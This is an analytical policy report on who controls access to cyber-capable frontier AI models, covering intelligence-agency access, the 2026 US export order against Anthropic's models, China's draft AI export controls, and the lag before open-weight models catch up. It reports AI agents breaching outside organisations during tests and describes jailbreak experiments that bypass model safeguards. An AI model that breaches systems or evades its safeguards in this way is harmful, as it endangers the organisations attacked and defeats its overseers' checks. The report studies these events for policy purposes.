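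British intelligence agencies seem to have gained access to Mythos through safety testing. In its April report on the NSA, Axios wrote that the NSA's British counterparts had said they could use the model through AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. This evidence is somewhat stronger than the reports on the NSA because Axios attributes the claim to the British agencies themselves, but Axios does not say which agency spoke or what any of them do with the model.

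Early access lets testers find problems before a model is released. Before Mythos, Anthropic had shared early versions of its safeguards with AISI and its American equivalent, CAISI, and government testers found weaknesses that the company could then fix. But if an intelligence agency can use the same route, its government has a way to get the model that ordinary applicants don't. AISI's published tests of Mythos are public evidence that it had the model, but they don't show what British intelligence agencies did with it.

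### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The NSA was using Mythos while its parent, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), was trying to remove Anthropic from its supply chain. The department had demanded that Anthropic make its models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the department called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved to stop doing business with it and to make the department's suppliers do the same. The two sides were still in court in June. The Decoder reports that supplies to the NSA were exempt from the ban.

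Offensive cyber was not among the uses Anthropic refused. Amodei (2026), its chief executive, had no objection to military work in general, and pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In a later statement on the dispute, Anthropic listed "cyber operations" among the work it was proud to have supported and said its two exceptions had been its only concerns. The term could mean defence, attack or both, but if Anthropic had objected to hacking foreign governments, it would have had an obvious reason to make that a third exception.

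Some months earlier, Anthropic had apparently planned to let customers such as the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, its line of models for national security, as long as a person stayed involved. This account comes from one unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic plans national security expansion* (2025), who said the department was then using Claude only for tasks such as analysing cyber threats. Anthropic did not respond to Axios, and its later statement does not make clear whether the plan went ahead as described.

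Anthropic's published rules are stricter. Its usage policy forbids customers to bypass security controls without authorisation, but exempts security work that the system's owner has approved. An NSA operation against Chinese networks would not have the owner's approval, so the general policy would ban it. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lets Anthropic adjust its rules by contract for selected government customers, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis, but it keeps the bans on domestic surveillance and "malicious cyber operations".

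If the Financial Times' report is accurate, there are two obvious ways it could be consistent with this text. Anthropic may not regard a lawful operation by its own government as malicious, or the NSA's contract may contain terms that aren't on the public page. The first explanation would fit Anthropic's earlier statements well, and would mean that whether hacking counts as "malicious" depends partly on who does it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the contract.

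The two exceptions still matter for state power. The phone hacking in Poland, for example, was domestic surveillance, and a government could use AI to do the same to far more people. Anthropic tried to prevent mass domestic surveillance through its contract, but an operation against one politician might not count as mass surveillance, and the exceptions don't limit spying abroad. A contractual ban also works only if the developer learns of a breach, which is harder when the customer's work is secret.

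### The developers themselves

The developer can use the model before anyone else and can keep using it while withholding it from others. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the launch and found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. After GPT-5.6-Cyber finished training, OpenAI used it for similar work on browsers, phones and databases. Both companies say they reported flaws to the people who could fix them. But their staff did not have to apply for permission to use capabilities that an intelligence agency would pay for.

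Developers control the model itself as well as access to it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer requests, a change that ordinary customers of a closed model cannot get just by asking. Anthropic's rules allow it to narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A chosen firm therefore depends on the developer's continued goodwill, as may an allied agency that builds its daily work around the model.

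A developer's internal users include AI agents as well as staff, because developers also run models as agents with fewer safeguards for testing or research. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

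### Access by tier

The table below covers April to December 2026. Where access or its purpose rests on unconfirmed reports, the entry says so.

| Tier | Claude Mythos | OpenAI's cyber models and GPT-6 Astra | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff, for weeks before the April launch and ever since | Staff, including on specialised models that refuse less | The company's own rules |
| Home state (the US) | The NSA by April and CISA by mid-June, both on unnamed sources; one report of offensive use by the NSA | Among the testers with Astra's full cyber functions, according to Fortune; agencies not named | Contracts that are mostly secret; Anthropic's two exceptions; White House limits |
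| Chosen firms | About 50 organisations in April and 150 more in June, some of them public bodies; verified applicants by tier from October | Approved firms and individuals through Daybreak; a few infrastructure operators with Astra's full functions | Vetting, monitoring, and permission from the owner of any system they attack |
| Allied agencies | British intelligence through AISI, according to Axios; NATO and ENISA, according to the Financial Times | NATO, ENISA, the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry | The developer's consent, and a review with the US government for Anthropic's top tier |
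| Everyone else | No Mythos without verification; public Claude models that block most cyber work | Astra without its strongest cyber functions | Safeguards that refuse or block requests |

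## How do governments control cyber-capable models as strategic assets?

Developers choose most of the outside users of a withheld model, but their home state can overrule them. The US government did so in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two newest models. China proposed export controls on AI in October. Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. Governments have mostly used them for weapons and for civilian products that a rival's armed forces could use.

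### An earlier attempt with hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of sensitive exports, which each member then controls through its own laws. In 2013 it had 41 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. That December, the members added products for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software" to the lists, partly because Western firms had been selling spyware to repressive governments.

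The Wassenaar members did not intend their export controls to restrict ordinary security research, but the wording was broad enough to cover some of it. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the controls in 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign colleague. The department withdrew the proposal. In 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect only in 2022.

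The 2013 controls cover products specially designed or modified for intrusion, so they probably do not cover a general-purpose AI model. A government that wanted to restrict such a model quickly would therefore need another legal basis.

### From voluntary testing to an export order

By April 2026 the White House was already influencing who could use Mythos. It rejected Anthropic's plan to give the model to roughly 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Officials worried that Anthropic had too little computing power and that adding users might limit the government's own access.

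In early May, officials were debating how to vet new models before release. Some wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump issued an executive order along those lines on 2 June. It lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model with advanced hacking ability before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

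Ten days later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, News Times (2026) reported, based on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public counterpart to Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to block hacking. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

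Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone, though its older models kept running.

Anthropic and the government disagree about what prompted the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In his account, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown a serious way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government used export controls as a last resort. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The company also disputes that it refused to cooperate. According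 to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading. That favours Anthropic's account, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Outsiders can't judge how serious the bypass was without that evaluation.

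The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic said it could now serve American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to DW, he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the work done in the interim as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

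OpenAI accepted a milder restriction in the same period. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its next models to a small group of partners first, and it told the government who they were. No export order is publicly known to have required this.

### The danger named in the order

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can then tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at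 once, without public consultation.

In the letter, Lutnick warned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models. He explained the withdrawal in similar terms, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the two models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The US government justified its order by the danger that a rival state's spies would get the models, whereas company frameworks mostly address what any malicious customer could do.

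The order therefore restricted access by nationality. Christakis points out that it did not cover an American criminal, while a French or British specialist protecting a power grid lost access. This makes less sense as a way to prevent crime than as a way to keep a capability from rival states, although it also cut off allies.

However, the law may have shaped the government's explanation. Christakis argues that no other power would have let the government stop Fable 5 so quickly. Emergency sanctions powers require a declared national emergency with a largely foreign source. The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing what companies make than to recalling a product, and no agency can recall AI software the way a regulator can recall a drug. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. If so, officials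 may have worried about what any user could do with Fable 5, then described a foreign military threat because the export rules required one.

The letter is therefore better evidence of how American law can treat a model than of what officials feared. The White House's decision in April is a better guide to their fears, because officials reportedly worried about the government's own supply of Mythos even though no statute required them to.

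### Objections to the order

Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible on its face, but the order had to stretch the idea of an export. Export law covers "technology", which includes the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A model's weights fit this description fairly well, since running the model requires them. But Anthropic's weights never left its servers, and its customers only exchanged text with the model.

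The Commerce Department had long treated similar uses of online software as outside export law. Mayer Brown cites the department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which many companies had relied. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Reddie (2026) argues more broadly in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls fit this case poorly, because they regulate the movement of things and only access to a capability crossed the border.

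The department could answer that access can amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A Chinese company might copy much of Fable 5's ability this way without seeing its weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, replies that distillation is like reconstructing a program's source code from the finished product. An engineer can do that with a lot of work, but the regulations do not treat giving the finished product to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, though distilling a model may be more practical than reconstructing a large program.

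Rozenshtein suggests that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a hacking tool. This could justify blocking such answers, but to justify blocking the whole model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not filter them out, which the two sides dispute.

The order's worldwide reach is harder to defend. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to foreigners everywhere. A Russian agency could evade a ban limited to Russia by posing as a French company, but the same is true of many exports. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

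The government had published no criteria either. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what tests the decision was based on, whether the department had applied the same standard to other models, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the Export Control Reform Act.

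Kessler gave a partial answer in July, when he told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that an is-informed letter did not require their review (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about section 744.22, but the members had asked about a separate requirement in the Act.

The missing criteria matter because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to cut the company off. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but with a published threshold, the department could have shown that it was treating Anthropic like any other developer. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could still publish one by identifying the technical features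 that concern it and listing them as an industry-wide control.

Anthropic wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, citing a new evaluation of the risk rather than doubt about his powers. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the procedure in the June executive order. That order still forbids mandatory approval, so CEPA overstates the law when it concludes that the export controls turned voluntary review into required oversight. But any developer that saw Anthropic lose its best products for weeks has a strong reason to volunteer for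 review.

### The NSA as judge and customer

Under the executive order, national security agencies design classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". He must consult other offices, including CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The US government therefore has its own cyber threshold, but outsiders can't compare it with the companies' thresholds because the tests are secret.

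The NSA also has an interest in the results, because a model that does well on a test of hacking ability could be dangerous, and the agency's own hackers might want to use it. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference that the agency wanted to be able to use every model and intended to "take advantage of that". In May Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had argued that it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to get early access to models useful for hacking and defence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

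A separate national security directive in June told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and encouraged them to buy from several suppliers. Developers who join the programme to have a model checked for misuse could therefore also be giving a future customer an early look at it. Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model, so it is unclear how far this has gone. The White House has told developers that the programme will not cover open-weight models.

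The NSA's own access proved less secure than Kosiba's remarks might suggest. Two unnamed people told DiMolfetta that some NSA analysts learned in June that they would lose Mythos 5 because of the export order. One of these sources thought the agency might still use earlier versions under existing arrangements. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing and could no longer do so. The order restricted foreigners' access, but it had forced Anthropic to withdraw the models more widely. The New York Times reported that the NSA had no part in the decision.

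The same official said that Senator Mark Warner had misunderstood a description of authorised tests on internal networks. Warner had said the NSA's director told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, a claim that had spread widely that month.

The NSA has since recovered its access, and the New York Times reports that the agency is using Mythos experimentally on American military networks and to look for weaknesses in rival states' networks. Contracts set some limits on such use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a new government AI contract would keep the model away from Americans' data, and that the White House wanted other companies to accept similar terms.

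### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. They would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The table shows the main provisions for AI models, as news organisations have reported them.

| Proposed treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
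| Prohibited | Tools able to attack critical infrastructure or government networks or to threaten military targets; core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data; AI agents that serve infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Licence required | Core technology, including weights and source code, of models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage |
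| Simpler or automatic licensing | Exports involving open-source AI; models that a Chinese company runs on its own servers abroad |
| Not covered | Open-source technology and research that is already public |

Reports differ on which AI technology China's draft export rules would ban. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg, describe a ban on AI tools that can attack infrastructure, government networks or military targets. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes a ban on agents that serve such systems. Banning the attack tools would keep a weapon from foreigners, while banning the agents would protect technology that reveals how China's own systems work. The draft contains 14 prohibitions, so it may do both.

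According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a commerce ministry spokesperson justified the plan by citing the risk that "non-state actors or malicious entities" would attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* adds that the ministry was concerned about AI that could write and modify malware by itself. The ministry's reasoning resembles that in American companies' safety frameworks and, unlike Lutnick's letter, does not single out foreign intelligence services.

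Concern about misuse does not fully explain the draft. A top-ten world ranking measures how competitive a Chinese model is, not how dangerous it is. Size is a somewhat better guide to danger, because larger models tend to be more capable, but it does not measure hacking ability. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that China has recently used its export list mainly for technologies it dominates and can use as leverage over other countries, such as rare earth processing. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking in Asia, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees the cyber capabilities of Chinese models as "strategic assets". An export ban would not stop Chinese intelligence agencies from using a model at home.

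The draft also addresses the question that Lutnick's letter left open, and would count running a covered model on servers abroad as an export. Reports of the draft do not make clear how the ministry would treat requests that a foreign customer sends to a server in China.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and Bloomberg still described the plan as a draft two days later. But one part of it took effect on 16 October, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance and to register those already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license. Some Chinese developers have responded to the plan by reducing the hacking ability of their new models.

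### States that depend on foreign models

Many European politicians took the June shutdown as a warning. Christakis quotes French politicians from the far right to the far left who drew similar lessons. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, called the order a "kill switch", and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesperson said the episode showed that Europe needed technological sovereignty, and added that such measures should not discriminate against partners. A former American official called it "absurd" to bar Canadians from a model while allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China.

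Christakis rejects the idea that Washington aimed the order at Europe. The models were unavailable in the United States too, and the government seems to have been content with that. He is probably right about the first two weeks. But when Lutnick restored Mythos 5 on 26 June, Washington put American organisations first and made allied ones wait a few days.

*Sovereign by necessity*, by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, divides the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all the others to varying degrees. It argues that frontier models are becoming important for defending hospitals, banks and power grids. If so, a country that relies on a foreign model has a weakness in its national defences, because the producer state can cut off access within days and without notice, even if the two countries are allies.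 Customers in allied countries lost access to the two Anthropic models in June and had no contractual remedy.

The shutdown is good evidence that a producer state can revoke access, but weaker evidence of how much harm this does. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss, but cites no attack that succeeded because of it. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do what alarmed the government, defenders could have switched to those. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger lies mostly in the future, since most intrusions still exploit basic security failings. They expect the dependence to become more serious as models improve.

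Few countries can avoid relying on foreign frontier models by building their own. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and that the cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend that governments combine several partial remedies: running models on computers they control, keeping open-weight models in reserve, pooling resources with their neighbours, training more specialists, and fixing the ordinary weaknesses that most attackers use.

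Woodward and Rogoyski also want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee from the developer alone would have done little good in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. An ally would need a guarantee from the US government, and would have to trust the government to honor it in a crisis.

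## How long does withholding keep the capability in few hands?

A guarantee of access matters less if an ally can get a similar model elsewhere a few months later. A developer's lead can end when a rival trains an equally capable model, someone releases an open-weight one, better software raises a weaker model to the same level, or the withheld model leaks. The capability reaches different people in each case, since a rival may withhold its model too, while anyone can download an open-weight one.

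### Rival developers

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted about three weeks, judging by AISI's tests. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and on 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, the next best. The gap between the top two is too small to show that GPT-5.5 was better.

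Sources give different completion rates for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, because AISI reported two sets of results. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the April results, in which GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI doesn't explain GPT-5.5's additional success, which could easily be chance. The newer Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 runs of Cooling Tower, an industrial simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. Anthropic apparently regained some of its lead by improving a model it had already announced.

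The Decoder reports that AISI thinks AI models' hacking ability increasingly comes from general progress in programming and working independently, without special training. If so, any company that keeps up with the frontier will build models with this ability whether or not it wants to, and one company's restraint can't delay the others for long.

But a rival's success may only add one more company to the few that have the capability. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

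### Open-weight models up to July

An open-weight release spreads the capability much further. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI compared each open model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has few networks to test on. A model can also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for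 the next step.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's, which supports the four-month figure. Neither institute had yet seen an open model match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon one would.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the next candidate. British and American testers gave it ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model tries to turn a known vulnerability in Chrome's V8 engine into a working exploit. It has to reach the flawed code and crash the program, then try to read and change memory that should be off limits and take control of which instructions run next. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. A model gets credit for partial progress, so it can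 score fairly well without producing a complete exploit.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | Not given here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on The Last Ones | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |

The closed models' ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder, and the other figures come from UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten runs, but its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The network also contained a route put there deliberately for the attacker.

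These tests were preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. *Sovereign by necessity* also cautions that the closed models had their safeguards disabled, so the comparison is not with the versions the public can use. The comparison is still useful for judging who holds the capability, because developers and some of their chosen users have versions with fewer safeguards.

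### GLM-5.3 and the newer measurements

Z.ai soon released a stronger open model, GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time to evaluate the model's safety with vetted security partners.

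In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. Their main result, as reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), was that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). On this test, an open model had almost matched the withheld one less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

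Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Kumari describes another experiment, in which a smaller version of the model turned two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. Those figures don't cover the attacker's whole job, because someone still had to choose the flaws and would need to get the exploit to a victim.

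Barry, of the AI progress research group Epoch AI, estimates a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of cyber ability instead of a single benchmark. Counted back from August, the estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, which predate Mythos Preview. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's result, since a model can catch up in writing exploits before everything else.

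| Open-weight model | Source and test | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall cyber ability | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, exploit development | About 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

About half a year is therefore a reasonable summary, but developers have the capability for slightly longer because their staff can use a model before it is announced.

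A short lag can also leave a large gap in ability. In February AISI estimated that the hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete were doubling in length every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long as the leading model can. The open model may match the model the developer withheld in spring, but by then the developer has a better one. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench within days of GLM-5.3's release, and in November OpenAI gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it calls "a major leap in security research" (*GPT‑6 Cyber*).

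The gap may be smaller in less demanding work. In November the testing company Vals had several models try to break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED report, says a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one organisation's network into another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21. But an attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker with many possible victims might prefer the weaker model.

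### Better software around a weaker model

Developers withhold models, but attackers use a model together with other software, often called a scaffold or harness, that gives the model tools, stores what it has learned and decides what it should try next. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that hacking ability belongs to the model and harness together. They regard restricting access to a model as necessary but not sufficient, since someone with a better harness might get similar results from a model anyone can download.

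The researchers tested the idea with a model of only 1.2 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. They planted nine weaknesses in a program and built a harness that searched the code for suspicious patterns, supplied a hand-made collection of exploits, and checked for memory errors as the program ran. The model and harness together found all nine weaknesses. Without the hand-made parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. It found two under a looser standard that required only pointing to the right line of code.

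The experiment shows that people who test a whole system can credit the model with work its tools did. It is much weaker evidence that a tiny model makes people dangerous, because the researchers put much of the necessary knowledge into the harness, which a novice could not have done. This supports the obvious reply to their argument, that good harnesses take skill to build. The target program also had planted flaws, and searching for known patterns probably works better there than on well-tested commercial software.

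AgentFlow, a separate project that Riegler and colleagues cite, is stronger evidence for their claim. It automatically redesigns the harness while keeping the model the same. With an open-weight model, it found ten zero-days in a web browser that people actually use, including two critical ones that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. But the search used 192 specialised processors for seven days. An intelligence agency or large company could easily afford this, but most criminals would struggle to.

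Once someone has built a good harness, the need for skill protects less, because software is easy to copy and criminal groups could rent it out as they do their other tools. A withheld model might therefore lose much of its advantage even if no new model appears.

### Leaks and copying

If someone stole the weights of a withheld model, the developer could lose its lead overnight, because the thief could use the model as freely as an open-weight one. A stolen password is less serious, since the developer can close the account when it notices. Expanding a restricted programme to help more defenders also adds people who could lose a password or misuse their access.

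An outsider can also try to get past a closed model's safeguards with prompts, which is usually called jailbreaking. In January 2026 Riegler and colleagues made 225 automated attempts on each of two older models. An AI judge rated 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a researcher who read those answers found no usable harmful instructions in them. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, 45.8% of the attempts did produce usable harmful instructions. Only one person checked the answers, and most of the tasks were not about hacking, but the results suggest that a count of successful jailbreaks can greatly exaggerate how much harmful information a model has given out.

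Distillation can also leak capability, though more slowly. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. GLM-5.2 came out about seven weeks after AISI published its test of GPT-5.5, so any copying would have had to be quick.

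The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that a company can't train on answers a model refuses to give, so it might copy a public model's general programming ability but get few examples of finished exploits. If so, withholding the hacking functions also slows copying of them, even when the rest of the model is public.

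### Chinese developers hold back

Estimates of the lag assume someone will keep releasing strong open models. In late 2026 several Chinese developers became more cautious after their government drafted export controls. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced its Hy4 model's hacking capability before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights. This matters especially because Qwen models have been among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world.

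If these companies continue, open models could fall further behind the closed frontier in hacking while keeping up in other work. But users may be able to restore the ability in a model whose weights are public. One way to reduce the ability is to leave hacking material out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that this was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". AISI found that a similar method worked for biological models, but that fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on new data, might undo it. Hacking may differ from biology, but the same weakness seems likely because plenty of hacking material is public.

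The change also comes too late for models that people have already downloaded. Ding and Anderson report that in October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. They do not report how much the model helped or whether the hackers would have succeeded without it. But the attacks show that some hackers find the existing open models useful, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can recall the copies.

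A developer that weakens its public model can still keep a stronger version for itself or its government. If a Chinese company did this, it would limit access much as Anthropic does, and the company and perhaps Chinese agencies would be among those that keep the capability.

### Who is exposed when the open model arrives

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities. Whether the lag is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can install repairs. If engineers with a withheld model find a flaw in a widely used program on 1 January, and an open model able to find and exploit it appears on 1 July, defenders have six months to install a repair before that open model can be used against them.

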